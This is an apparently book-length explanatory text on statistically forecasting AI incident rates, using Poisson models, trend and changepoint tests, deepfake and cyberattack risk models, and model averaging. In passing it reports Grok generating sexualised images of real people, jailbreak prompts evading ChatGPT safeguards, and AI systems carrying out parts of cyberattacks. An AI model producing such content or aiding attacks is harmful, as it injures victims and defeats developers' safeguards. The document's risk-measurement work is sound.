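A product update can suddenly change the incident rate. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) describes how an update to xAI's Grok in late December 2025 let people sexualise images of real women and minors. By one estimate, Grok produced 6,700 sexualised images an hour. xAI then restricted image generation to paying subscribers and said it had blocked edits of real people in revealing clothing. An average from the months before the update would have missed the surge, and using the weeks after it instead might overstate the rate under the new restrictions.

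Giving AI systems more tools and permissions lets them do more of an attacker's work. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of reported cyberattacks involving AI, lists 27 attacks for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. AI reportedly carried out part of the attack itself in none of the 2024 cases, 13 of the 2025 cases and 79 of the 2026 cases. Increases this large are not due to chance. They could partly reflect greater attention to these attacks, because the list counts published reports and an attack that AI helped to carry out is more newsworthy.

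Learning by misusers pushes the incident rate up, and fixes by developers push it down. Cebrian and colleagues examined more than 1,400 jailbreak prompts collected from December 2022 to December 2023. The prompts became more frequent and sophisticated until June 2023, when an update to ChatGPT made them harder to use, and their number then fell. The researchers estimated the update's effect by comparison with a projection of the earlier growth, so the estimate depends on the assumption that this growth would have continued without the update.

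Engineers call the improvement from repeated fixes reliability growth. NIST, the US standards institute, describes a model in which the failure rate falls while engineers test and fix a system, then stays constant at the improved level. This supports assuming a stable rate for a product its developer no longer changes. Developers are still changing most AI assistants, and even if they stop, attackers can keep looking for new methods.

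The total number of incidents can also look steadier than the numbers for particular types. Booth reports that incidents involving AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, while those involving malicious use had grown eightfold since 2022. Someone forecasting fraud would therefore learn little from testing the trend in all AI incidents.

### Shared flaws and clusters

Thousands of customers may use the same model, so a single flaw can cause failures for many of them at once, which engineers call common-cause failure. A shared trigger outside the system can have the same effect. Business Standard's *Global coordination, clear standards key as AI scales* (2026) reports that Marko Grobelnik, Slovenia's digital champion at the European Commission, said incidents spike before elections.

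A year without incidents is weaker evidence of improved safety if incidents come in clusters. Suppose an assistant averages six incidents a year. If they are independent, the chance of a year without any is e^(−6), or 0.25%, so such a year would be strong evidence that the assistant had become safer. Now suppose that incidents always come in groups of six, because each new jailbreak spreads to six attackers, and that one such jailbreak appears a year on average. The chance of a year without incidents is then e^(−1), or 37%, so such a year could easily be luck.

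To check for clusters, a forecaster can divide the variance of the monthly counts, s², by their mean, x̄:

D = s² / x̄

For a Poisson process, D is about 1. If incidents arrive in groups of k, and an average of m groups arrive each month, the mean is km and the variance is k²m, so D = k. A value above 1 indicates overdispersion but not its cause, since a rate that changes from month to month also raises D, even when incidents are otherwise independent.

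In the worked example, the monthly counts have a mean of 0.167 and a variance of 0.145, so D is 0.87. Any four incidents in four different months would give the same D, even if the months were 21, 22, 23 and 24, because D doesn't depend on the order of the monthly counts. If two of the four had fallen in the same month, D would have been 1.39. Four incidents scattered at random over 24 months have a 77% chance of falling in different months, so a D of 0.87 is weak evidence against clusters.

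Abraham and colleagues analyzed a longer series, the self-driving car incidents in the AI Incident Database. They counted incidents by the month they happened and found a mean of 0.62 and a variance of 0.75, which gives a D of 1.2. For a Poisson process observed over n months, D typically differs from 1 by about √(2/(n − 1)) by chance, which is 0.13 for their 128 months. A value of 1.2 is therefore slightly high, but still close to Poisson. The researchers also tried a model that allows for extra variation, and it fitted hardly any better.

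The same paper also gives variances 12 to 14 times the mean. These figures appear to come from counting news reports by publication date. The database has 565 reports on 75 car incidents, an average of 7.5 each, so one widely covered crash produces many reports in a short time. Most of the clustering is in the news coverage, so a forecaster who used these figures would overestimate how strongly crashes cluster.

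### The Laplace trend test

To find a trend, the forecaster has to look at when the incidents happened. If the rate is constant and incidents are independent, each one is equally likely to fall at any moment in the record. Their average date should therefore be near the middle. If there are n incidents at times T₁ to Tₙ in a record of length τ, the sum of the times has an expected value of nτ/2 and a variance of nτ²/12. The Laplace test measures how far the actual sum is from the expected one, in standard deviations:

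U = (T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ − nτ/2) / (τ√(n/12))

A positive U means that incidents came late in the record, as they would if the rate were rising. At the usual 5% level, a one-sided test rejects a constant rate if U is above 1.645. Lindqvist (2014), in *TMA4275 Lifetime Analysis*, also suggests plotting the running total of incidents and checking by eye whether it curves upwards, as it should if the rate is rising, or follows a straight line, as it should if the rate is constant.

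The company's incidents add up to 62 months, compared with an expected 48:

U = (62 − 48) / (24 × √(4/12)) = 14 / 13.86 = 1.01

The one-sided p-value is about 0.16, so the test does not reject a stable rate. If the rate were constant, incidents would be concentrated at least this heavily towards the end of the record about 16% of the time. The exact distribution of the sum, which *Minimax and adaptive tests for detecting abrupt and possibly transitory changes* (2021) uses instead of the normal approximation, also gives 0.16.

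A different test would not help much. *Adaptive tests of homogeneity for a Poisson process* (2009) cites a comparison of six tests for a rising rate in which the Laplace test was one of the two best. The Military Handbook test, which adds the logarithms of the times, gives the company a p-value of 0.18.

The company can also run the Laplace test with sessions in place of months. If sessions were evenly spread within each year, the incidents happened after 5, 15, 27.5 and 37.5 million sessions out of 40 million. This gives a U of only 0.22, with a p-value of about 0.4. The slight tendency for incidents to fall in the second year has almost disappeared, which is consistent with growth in use having caused it.

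#### False trends from clusters and pooled records

Clusters can make a trend appear where there is none. Suppose each incident had four victims, and the company counted victims instead of incidents. It would have 16 events on the same four dates. U would double to 2.02, with a p-value of 0.02, although the company would have learned nothing new about when incidents happen. The Laplace test assumes that events are independent, so it would greatly overstate the evidence for a trend.

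*On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2007) warns that the test can be seriously misleading when events do not follow a Poisson process. A common correction, the Lewis–Robinson test, divides U by the coefficient of variation of the gaps between events (their standard deviation divided by their mean), so irregular gaps make U smaller. The correction needs far more data than the company has. In *A Class of Tests for Trend in Time Censored Recurrent Event Data* (2018), a test of this type detected steady trends best, but the simulations used 5 or 25 systems with about 20 events each.

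Combining records can also create a false trend. Frank Proschan studied air-conditioner failures on 17 Boeing 720 aircraft. In the combined data, a unit seemed less likely to fail the longer it had run since its last failure. His explanation was that each aircraft had its own constant failure rate, and that the long gaps between failures came mostly from the more reliable aircraft. *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* fitted a model that allowed for both differences between aircraft and a trend. It confirmed the differences but also found a slight rise in the failure rate (p = 0.022). Pooling incidents from many AI products could mislead in the same way, because the long gaps between incidents will come mostly from the safer products.

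A sounder way to combine records is to compare the time of each incident with the midpoint of that product's record, then add up the differences. This allows each product to have a different incident rate. If an insurer had ten independent clients with records like the company's, the combined U would be 3.2, with a p-value below 0.001. The insurer could therefore detect a shared trend that no client could detect from its own record.

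### How much growth the test would miss

The company's result is reassuring only if the test would probably have detected a dangerous rise. Suppose the rate really doubled every nine months, so that it grew more than sixfold over the 24 months. The average incident would then fall 64.6% of the way through the record instead of halfway. With n incidents, the expected value of U is

(0.646 − 0.5) × √(12n) ≈ 0.505√n

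For an even chance of detection, this has to reach about 1.645:

n = (1.645 / 0.505)² ≈ 10.6

The company would therefore need about 11 incidents in the same 24 months:

| Incidents in 24 months | Chance of detecting the rise at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| 4 | 26% |
| 11 | About 50% |
| 23 | 80% |

With only four incidents, the company would fail to detect a sixfold rise in the incident rate about three times out of four. The company's result isn't evidence against such a rise, because the expected U for four incidents under this growth is 1.01, the same value the company found. If the rate did grow this much, the rate at month 24 is 2.2 times the two-year average.

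The record is also only weak evidence of growth. Given that there were four incidents, their dates are only 1.7 times as likely if the rate doubled every nine months as they are if it stayed constant, and no other steady growth rate fits better. Someone who initially thought growth and a constant rate equally likely would now put the chance of growth at 63%. The choice between them therefore depends mainly on other information the company has, such as whether it has released a new model or attackers have started sharing methods.

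This makes Minitab's advice to keep the simpler model risky for a safety decision. The 5% level limits how often a forecaster announces a change that hasn't happened, but not how often the forecaster misses a real one. A company that considers a missed rise worse than a false alarm could use a 20% level instead. Its chance of detecting the sixfold rise with four incidents would go up from 26% to 58%, and the actual record, with a p-value of 0.16, would count as a warning. The company should choose the level before looking at the incidents.

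### Finding the date of a change

The Laplace test can miss a change that isn't a steady trend. Suppose a jailbreak caused incidents in months 11, 12, 12 and 13 before the company fixed it. The months add up to 48, so U would be zero. A changepoint test instead checks whether the rate shifted from one level to another at some date.

The test is simple if the company already has a date in mind, such as the release of a new model at the start of month 13. If the rate were constant, each incident would be equally likely to fall before or after the release. The probability that at least three of the four would fall after it is 5/16, or 31%. The probability that all four would is 1/16, or 6.25%, so no record of four incidents could show a rise at the 5% level in this test.

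If the date is unknown, the forecaster tries every possible date c. With n₁ incidents before it and n₂ after it, the improvement in fit from using two rates instead of one is

G = 2[n₁ ln(n₁τ / (nc)) + n₂ ln(n₂τ / (n(τ − c)))]

where a period without incidents contributes zero. The most likely changepoint is the date with the highest G. In the worked example, that is just before the first incident in month 6, where G is 2.3. This merely separates the quiet start from everything that followed. For a date chosen in advance, G would usually have to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the 5% level. The bar is higher after a search, because the best of many dates often looks impressive by chance.

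A longer series may have several changepoints. Abraham and colleagues used an algorithm called PELT, which divides the series into segments and chooses the division with the lowest value of

sum of (monthly value − segment mean)² + ρ × number of changepoints

The penalty ρ stops the algorithm from treating every fluctuation as a change. A higher penalty produces fewer segments, so the analyst's choice of ρ partly determines how many changes the algorithm finds.

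The method can detect a real change when the data are good. Cruise suspended its operations in October 2023, and its collisions in California's mandatory reports fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. The method detected this shift within three months. In the AI Incident Database, however, the average monthly count rose slightly after the suspension because media coverage had spiked.

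### Car incidents by incident date and by report date

The date an analyst assigns to each incident can reverse a trend. When Abraham and colleagues dated the car incidents in the AI Incident Database by when they happened, the monthly rate rose by 43.6% every 37 months (95% interval 10.5% to 86.8%). When they used report dates instead, the rate fell, apparently by 64% every 37 months.

A forecaster who wants to know when the danger changed should use incident dates. Report dates also depend on how long journalists take to cover each crash and how many articles they write about it. A few famous early crashes could therefore make the number of reports trend downward even if crashes were becoming more common.

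The rise by incident date is uncertain. The researchers also fitted a straight line to the monthly counts, which gave a rise of 0.006 incidents a month and a p-value of 0.775. The other model gave almost the same slope, but with a p-value of 0.007. With 128 months of data, a slope of that size should be clearly significant, so the 0.775 looks like a mistake.

Neither figure measures the danger per mile. A rise of 43.6% every 37 months would multiply incidents by about 3.5 over the whole record, but the researchers estimate that deployment grew roughly a hundredfold. Either the cars became much safer per mile or news outlets reported a much smaller share of their incidents.

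### The deepfake series

Abraham and colleagues found a much larger change in deepfakes. They analysed 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. PELT placed the main changepoint in March 2022. The risk signal averaged 0.43 standard deviations above its whole-period average over the 43 months from then until the end of the series. It never returned to its earlier level long enough to form a new segment.

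The rate of recorded deepfake incidents almost certainly changed around March 2022. The database averaged 0.2 or 0.3 incidents a month before then and 6.5 a month afterwards, or roughly 14 in the first five years and 280 in the next three and a half. Averaging the two periods and treating the result as a stable rate would be a mistake.

The risk signal is harder to interpret because it compares incidents with a model's prediction, not with the number of deepfakes. The researchers fitted a model that predicts each month's count from three inputs: the exposure measure, Google searches for "deepfake", and a smooth curve over time. The signal is the difference between the logarithms of the actual and predicted counts. Because the curve can accelerate, a positive signal means that incidents exceeded an already rising prediction, and incidents could be growing rapidly even when the signal is zero.

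The 43 months were elevated on average, but when the researchers grouped months by risk level and trend, only 30 of the 43 fell into high-risk groups. The period just before the changepoint was unusually low, at 0.83 standard deviations below average, while the first 40 months of the series were close to average. Part of the jump in March 2022 is therefore the end of a low period with only about six incidents.

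The date of the change is less certain than the change itself. With a lower penalty, PELT divided the series into five segments, the first well above average beginning in January 2023. When the researchers varied how quickly old GitHub stars lose their weight, the main break moved to February 2022 or September 2021. They link the March 2022 break to the release of easy face-swapping tools such as Roop, but in their own list of tools they date Roop's "viral explosion" to 2023. A forecaster can be fairly confident that the rate rose sometime between late 2021 and early 2023, but the evidence for any particular month or tool is weak.

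The series is also too sparse to show the effect of early policies. The researchers compared the three months before TikTok updated its deepfake policy in August 2020 with the three months after, and report that risk fell sharply (p = 0.002). At the average rate for that time, those six months would have contained one or two incidents, too few to support such a strong conclusion.

#### GitHub stars as a measure of exposure

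The researchers measure exposure by the weighted number of GitHub stars for eight deepfake projects. This measure has some advantages, since anyone can check it, it is available for every month, and it doesn't depend on how many incidents journalists report.

But the number of GitHub stars excludes people who make deepfakes with commercial services. Grok's users had no reason to star a GitHub project when they were producing thousands of sexualised images an hour. If scammers move from downloaded software to such services, exposure can grow quickly while the number of stars barely changes, and the rate per unit of exposure will seem to rise.

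The opposite error is also possible. From February to September 2025, the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most of any segment in the five-part division. Yet the risk signal was close to its long-run average, because its denominator, the number of stars, had grown so much. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk had returned to normal or the number of stars had just grown faster than the number of incidents.

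Another problem is that the exposure measure runs only from 10 to 100, so it can show at most a tenfold increase over the whole period, however much the use of deepfakes grew. Monthly incidents rose more than sixtyfold between the first and last of the five segments. Any growth the exposure measure misses ends up in the model's estimates of media attention, the time trend or excess risk. The series therefore can't be used to estimate the chance of harm per deepfake. The months since the break are a much better starting point than the full series for forecasting how many deepfake incidents the database will record.

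## Estimating probabilities when the rate is changing

Four incidents are too few to show whether the assistant's incident rate is rising, but the company needs a forecast for the next three months either way. It can keep the Poisson model and let the hazard rate vary over time, which statisticians call a non-stationary Poisson process. If λ(u) is the hazard rate at time u, and the window runs from s to s + t, then

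P(at least one) = 1 − e^(−Λ), where Λ = ∫ λ(u) du from s to s + t

If the hazard rate is plotted over time, Λ is the area under the curve across the window, and it equals the expected number of incidents. When the rate is constant, the area is a rectangle with height λ and width t, so Λ = λt, which gives the earlier formula, 1 − e^(−λt).

As before, the formula comes from multiplying the chances that each short slice of the window has no incident. The product depends only on the sum of the slices' rates, so it doesn't matter when in the window the dangerous period falls. Suppose the company expects an election to triple the rate for one of the three months. The area is 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/2 = 0.83, and the chance of at least one incident is 57%, whichever month the election falls in.

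The hard part is drawing the curve for future months. A forecaster can extend a trend, forecast exposure, rely more on recent data, or estimate the parts of the rate separately and combine them.

### Extending a trend

The usual curve for a growing rate is exponential:

λ(u) = αe^(βu)

The best fit is the curve with an area of 4 under it over the 24 months and an average incident time of month 15.5, matching the company's record. This gives α = 0.058 and β = 0.077, so the rate doubles about every nine months (ln 2/β) and reaches 0.37 incidents a month by month 24. The areas for the next three months are 0.38, 0.41 and 0.44, which add up to 1.23 expected incidents and give a 71% chance of at least one.

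With a constant rate, the same four incidents gave 39%, and the trend test could not choose between the two assumptions.

The 71% estimate is also very uncertain. The 95% interval for the rate's growth runs from about halving every nine months to about doubling every three months. The chance of an incident is 14% at the lower end and 98% at the upper end, where the next three months should bring as many incidents as the whole record so far.

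The estimate also depends on the choice of curve. Engineers often model failures of repairable machines with a power law, in which the failure rate grows in proportion to a power of the machine's age. A power law fits the company's four dates slightly better than the exponential curve does, but it gives 0.95 expected incidents and a 61% chance of at least one in the next three months. The curves diverge quickly after that. For the whole third year, the exponential curve predicts 7.2 incidents, the power law predicts 4.4, and a constant rate predicts 2.

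Extending a trend works best when the record contains dozens of incidents, the forecast period is much shorter than the record, and the growth has a known cause that is likely to continue. It fails when the cause stops. For example, extending the growth in jailbreak prompts from early 2023 would have missed the fall that followed ChatGPT's update in June.

### Forecasting exposure

If incidents have increased because more people use the assistant, the company can forecast use and multiply it by the rate per session:

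expected incidents = forecast sessions × incidents per session

Suppose the company expects 12 million sessions in the next three months, a little below the roughly 14 million it would have if use kept tripling every year. At one incident per 10 million sessions, the expected count is 1.2 and the probability of at least one is 70%.

This almost matches the 71% from the trend, but the two estimates aren't independent. Both use the same four incidents, and the growth in sessions may have produced the trend. A forecaster who multiplied the rising trend by the rising number of sessions would count the same growth twice.

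The exposure forecast has two advantages. A company usually knows more about its future use than about its future incidents, because it can look at signed contracts and planned launches. It also has to estimate only the rate per session from the incidents. If the forecast of 12 million sessions is right, the exact 95% interval for that rate gives a probability between 28% and 95%, which is still a wide range but narrower than the one from the trend.

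The method fails when the rate per session changes. Suppose customers start giving the assistant longer tasks, so that the average session contains twice as many actions. If risk rises in proportion to actions, 12 million new sessions carry as much risk as 24 million old ones, and the chance of an incident is 91%.

The rate can also fall, as it apparently did on the industry-wide indexes that Trout and colleagues built. But consumer products dominate their usage index, so the decline is a poor guide to the rate for a coding agent with access to a company's servers. An AI company should use its own rate per session if it has one, and treat the industry-wide decline as a reason to check whether that rate is changing.

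### Giving old data less weight

A forecaster who thinks the rate has changed but doesn't trust any particular curve can rely more on recent months. One way is to halve the weight of the data for every h months of age:

weight = 2^(−age/h)

The estimated rate is the sum of the incidents' weights divided by the sum of the months' weights. With a half-life of six months, the incident in month 23 has a weight of 0.89 and the one in month 6 has a weight of 0.125. The weights of all four incidents add up to 1.89, and those of the 24 months add up to 8.12. The rate is 0.23 incidents a month, which gives a 50% chance of an incident in the next three months.

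A shorter half-life reduces bias, because it removes more of the outdated months. It also increases noise, because the estimate depends on fewer incidents. To compare the two effects, suppose the rate really doubles every nine months, as in the exponential fit, so that the correct expected count for the next three months is 1.23:

| Half-life | Expected count from the company's record | Probability | Average underestimate if the rate is doubling | Standard deviation due to chance |
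|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 0.50 | 39% | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| 12 months | 0.60 | 45% | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 6 months | 0.70 | 50% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| 3 months | 0.85 | 57% | 0.41 | 0.57 |

A half-life of six months gives the smallest overall error in this case, though not by much. If the rate were constant, equal weights would be best because there would be no bias to remove. The company doesn't know whether the rate is changing, so it should choose the half-life based on how fast its product and its attackers change, before seeing how each choice changes the forecast.

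Discounting is a good choice when the rate drifts without a clear pattern, but its estimates always lag behind a rate that keeps rising. Even with a half-life of three months, the average estimate in the table is a third below the true rate.

If the rate changes in jumps, the company can fit a separate rate to each model generation. Suppose it replaced the underlying model at the start of month 13. The new model has had three incidents in 12 months, which gives 0.75 expected incidents in the next three months and a 53% chance of at least one. The exact 95% interval for that chance is 14% to 89%, compared with 13% to 72% for the full record. This estimate excludes the old model, but it is based on three incidents instead of four. Developers now often release several models a year, so a generation may be replaced before it has had a serious incident.

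### Building the rate from its parts

When there are hardly any incidents to extrapolate from, a forecaster can estimate the steps that lead to one. SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, has developed this approach in the most detail for cyberattacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the general method, which for an attack comes down to:

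expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

Leaving out the last factor gives the expected number of successful attacks, which can go into the Poisson formula. Suppose the company in the worked example estimates that 150 people will seriously try to misuse its assistant in the next three months, making 20 attempts each, and that one attempt in 4,000 will cause a serious incident. The expected number of incidents is then 0.75, and the chance of at least one is 53%.

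None of these estimates came from the incident record, so the method works even for a product that has never had an incident. But their errors multiply. If each of the three estimates could be off by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, a typical range for the expected count is 0.23 to 2.5, or a 20% to 92% probability of at least one incident. If all three are off by a factor of two in the same direction, the expected count is off by a factor of eight.

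#### SaferAI's nine models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It uses MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics, to break each attack into steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so small improvements in the steps multiply. If each of five steps has a 50% chance of success, 3.1% of attacks succeed. If AI raises each chance to 60%, 7.8% succeed, about two and a half times as many.

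For each type of attack, the researchers first used threat reports and case studies to estimate every factor for a world where attackers get no real benefit from AI. Then they asked how the factors would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks of a given difficulty from the Cybench and BountyBench benchmarks. For example, they might ask how likely a ransomware gang with such a system would be to get into a small firm's network.

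They asked 43 cybersecurity experts to answer these questions, and nine agreed. The experts gave their estimates, discussed them in a workshop and then revised them. Because ten factors and five levels of difficulty require 50 estimates from each expert, they covered only one of the nine attacks, ransomware against small firms. For the rest, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five different invented experts. The simulated experts' probability estimates were on average within 6% of the human ones. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. For the ransomware attack, the humans' estimate of how much AI would increase total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

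In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected harm. In the other two, which cover espionage and ransomware against large firms, expected harm fell. The fall is partly an artefact, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline, which cut off the high values that had raised the baseline's average. In almost every model, uncertainty about the total grew as the AI systems became more capable. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions or interpreting them as a forecast.

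The results are biased upwards because the models assume that defenders don't respond to better attacks and that attackers have full access to the AI system's dangerous capabilities. A developer could correct for the second assumption by multiplying the results by the chance that an attacker gets past its safeguards. The methodology also treats the number of attackers and their chance of success as independent, which could make the estimate too low, because more people will presumably try an attack that often works.

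A second approach includes defences in the model from the start. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* represents attackers' capabilities and defenders' controls as variables in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each variable depends on the variables that point to it. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, compare this approach with SaferAI's method and note that a standard network can't represent feedback, such as attackers adapting to a new defence. A network can also require many estimates, because a variable that depends on ten yes-or-no conditions needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations.

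#### Borrowing data from similar systems

Where a part has no data at all, Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, suggests starting from a similar process that doesn't use AI. A warehouse that installs AI-driven robots could start with the failure record of conventional ones, then update it as the new robots produce data of their own. To allow for failures that conventional robots don't have, the forecaster adds a small probability ε of an extreme failure:

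F(AI) = (1 − ε) × F(conventional) + ε × F(extreme)

where each F is a distribution of outcomes. The choice of ε can easily dominate the result. Suppose an ordinary failure costs $10,000, an extreme one costs $5 million, and the forecaster sets ε at 1%. The average failure then costs $59,900, and 83% of that comes from the extreme failures that nobody has observed. Conventional robots may still be a good guide to how often the new ones drop boxes, which is where borrowed data is most useful.

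### Does AI have parts that are stable enough?

SaferAI takes nuclear safety as its model, but critics doubt that AI is similar enough to a nuclear plant. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes how nuclear engineers estimate failure rates from historical data, component tests and expert judgment. A given type of pump fails at about the same rate each year, so engineers can combine the failure rates of thousands of parts. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) argues that neural networks don't divide into parts like this, and that AI systems can fail in new ways that no diagram of the system shows. Jackson and colleagues add that a jump in capability can suddenly change the probabilities.

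The modellers can reply that the parts they model are steps of an attack, not components of a neural network. Criminals stole passwords and encrypted files long before chatbots existed, so there is some record of how often these steps succeed. Murray and colleagues also tie their estimates to benchmark results, which lets them recalculate the risk when a more capable model appears. They point out that the nuclear industry also relies on expert judgment and took decades to refine its methods. Publishing a number for each step lets experts see exactly where they disagree.

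This is a good reply for familiar attacks, but Murray and colleagues accept that it is much weaker for new ones. Their example is unskilled hackers attacking a uranium processing plant. If this never happens without AI, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and multiplying zero by any increase still gives zero. The forecaster has to guess the absolute number instead. Loss of control is even harder to estimate because it has no historical record from before AI. Building the rate from parts is therefore least reliable for the unprecedented events that developers worry about most, and most reliable for familiar attacks like ransomware and fraud.

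### Capability trends as predictors

A forecaster might try to avoid these guesses by using a quantity that researchers measure regularly, such as AI capability. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, which is almost a sixfold increase a year.

If the company's incident rate had grown in proportion to task length, it would have risen 34-fold in 24 months, and the chance of an incident in the next three months would be 90%. The dates of the four incidents fit this assumption about as well as they fit a constant rate, but four incidents are too few to rule out much. The company has no evidence that its incident rate grows with task length.

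Public data don't establish a link either. Murray and colleagues say no objectively verifiable data connect a benchmark score to an increase in any of their risk factors, so they had to ask experts. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) reviews the main cyber benchmarks and warns that they don't estimate the probability of real-world incidents. It also cites another measure from the AI Security Institute, in which success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from roughly 10% to 50% in two years. That is a fivefold increase, whereas task length increased 34-fold over the same amount of time, so the forecast would depend heavily on which measure the forecaster chose.

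Recorded incidents have grown more slowly than task length. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites a report by the security company CrowdStrike that attacks by adversaries using AI rose 89% in a year. Entries in the AI Incident Database rose 55% in 2025. Calculating how much incidents rise for each doubling of task length would not show that the two are linked, because any two growing series would produce such a number. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that incident reports and threat intelligence are seldom enough to attribute a trend to AI with confidence.

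Incidents may not rise in proportion to AI capabilities, because attackers also need a motive, a target and access to the model, and defenders use AI too. Capability gains may also have no effect on incidents until one removes the last obstacle to an attack, after which incidents could jump.

To gather better evidence, Murray and colleagues suggest experiments that compare attackers' success with and without AI, with predictions published in advance. They also suggest that security companies watch for specific changes, such as the large increase in ransomware attacks per gang that one of the SaferAI models predicts once AI can solve all of BountyBench. Even then, it would be hard to attribute a rise in attacks to a particular level of capability, because capabilities and attacks are changing at the same time. For now, a jump in capability is a good reason to redo a forecast, but there is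 no reliable way to convert it into a new incident rate.

### Averaging over models

The company now has forecasts ranging from 39% to 71%, even without the one based on capability. It can combine them with Bayesian model averaging, which gives each model a weight, updates the weights according to how well each model fits the record, and averages the forecasts using those weights. If the company used only the model it found most convincing, its forecast would ignore the chance that the model is wrong.

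Suppose the company starts with a 50% belief that the rate is stable and divides the rest equally between three kinds of change:

| Rate | Weight before the record | Fit compared with a stable rate | Weight after the record | Probability for three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 50% | 1.0 | 57% | 39% |
| Halves every nine months | 17% | 0.2 | 4% | 14% |
| Doubles every nine months | 17% | 1.7 | 32% | 71% |
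| Doubles every three months | 17% | 0.4 | 7% | 98% |

The weighted average is 53%. The stable rate gains weight even though doubling every nine months fits best, because a company that doesn't know how fast the rate is changing has to spread its belief in change over several speeds, most of which fit badly. If the company had a reason to expect doubling every nine months in particular, it could put the whole 50% for a changing rate on that speed, and the average would rise to 59%.

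As with any uncertain rate, the company should average the probabilities, not the expected counts. Putting the average expected count of 0.97 into the Poisson formula would give 62%, which is too high.

Weather forecasters average models this way, and Jackson and colleagues report that the resulting probabilities are well calibrated. But weather forecasters can check their weights against new outcomes every day. With only four incidents, the final weights depend mostly on the starting weights. Averaging also can't correct a mistake that all the models share. If the company has failed to detect half of its incidents, every forecast in the table is too low.

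Models can be useful even when their estimates of risk differ. Jackson and colleagues describe two models that give very different estimates of yearly damage but rank three safeguards in the same order. A company choosing where to spend its budget may need only the ranking, but an insurer needs the level of risk to set a price.

### Checking forecasts against outcomes

The best way to test a forecast is to compare it with what happens next, but for serious incidents this takes a long time. Suppose the company makes the same two forecasts every quarter, a 39% and a 71% chance of at least one incident, and the second is correct. If it records only whether an incident happened, it would take about 15 quarters on average for the evidence to favour the second forecast by 20 to 1. Recording how many incidents happened each quarter would cut this to about eight quarters, but the developer may replace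 the product's model several times in those two years.

Jackson and colleagues point out that, for catastrophic risks, waiting for enough outcomes to check a forecast would defeat its purpose. They suggest checking parts of a model separately and testing whether its conclusions hold under reasonable changes to the inputs. A company can also test its method on more frequent events, such as minor incidents, and look for forecasts that are consistently too high or too low. These checks can expose a bad model, but a model that passes them could still be wrong about severe incidents.

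It helps to write down in advance what would count as a failed prediction. Murray and colleagues say that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears, that is significant evidence against the model. However, their cyber models assume unchanging defences, so a supporter of the model could always say that damage didn't rise because security improved. To prevent this, the forecaster would have to state how much defences can improve before the prediction no longer applies.

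Forecasts of how many incidents a database will record are easier to check. A team at a hackathon fitted a Poisson model to the yearly totals in the AI Incident Database, letting growth change in 2021 and giving recent years more weight. The team tested it by hiding later years and predicting them one at a time:

| Year | Team's forecast | Total in the team's data |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 91 | 98 |
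| 2023 | 120 | 149 |
| 2024 | 204 | 215 |

The average error was about 16 incidents, compared with 26 for a simpler method based on the average of the last three years. The forecast was too low every time, which suggests the model underestimated growth. The team adjusted its 90% ranges until all three totals fell inside them, so these years can't show whether the ranges are reliable.

The forecast for 2025 was 302 incidents, and *The Watchtower Imperative* gives the actual number as 362. In a Poisson process with an expected count of 302, chance would typically move the total by about 17, so a difference of 60 suggests that the forecast rate was too low. Part of the error may come from the starting point, because the team's data had 215 incidents for 2024 and other counts have 233. Repeating the previous year's growth of 56% would have given 364, only 2 more than the actual number, but one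 success for a method chosen in hindsight is weak evidence that it is better.

Small errors in the estimated growth rate become large errors in a forecast several years ahead. The team's range for 2030 is about 1,250 to 2,500 recorded incidents. If the yearly total kept growing as fast as it did in 2025, it would reach about 3,300 in 2030. Late entries can raise a year's total after the year ends, so anyone who publishes such a forecast should specify the date on which they will read the count.

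## Reusing a safety record after the model or its use has changed

Most of the forecasts so far have treated the assistant's 24-month record as evidence about the assistant the company will run next quarter. If the company replaces the underlying model, gives the assistant a browser or opens it to schoolchildren, part of that record no longer applies, and the company has to decide how much of it to use.

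Starting again from nothing is slow. Suppose the company wants to show, with 95% confidence, that the new model causes fewer than one serious incident per 10 million sessions. By the rule of three, it needs 30 million sessions without an incident. At 12 million sessions a quarter, that takes seven and a half months, which may be longer than the model stays in use. Even a model with half the permitted rate has only a 22% chance of getting through 30 million sessions without an incident, so the company could easily fail to show that a safe enough model meets the limit.

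Developers of self-driving cars have the same problem on a larger scale. Researchers at the RAND Corporation calculated that a developer's cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. Strigini (2021) converts this into 12.5 years of continuous driving by 100 cars at 25 miles an hour. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) notes that only large-scale deployment can supply this evidence, but the developer needs confidence in the car's safety before deploying it on that scale.

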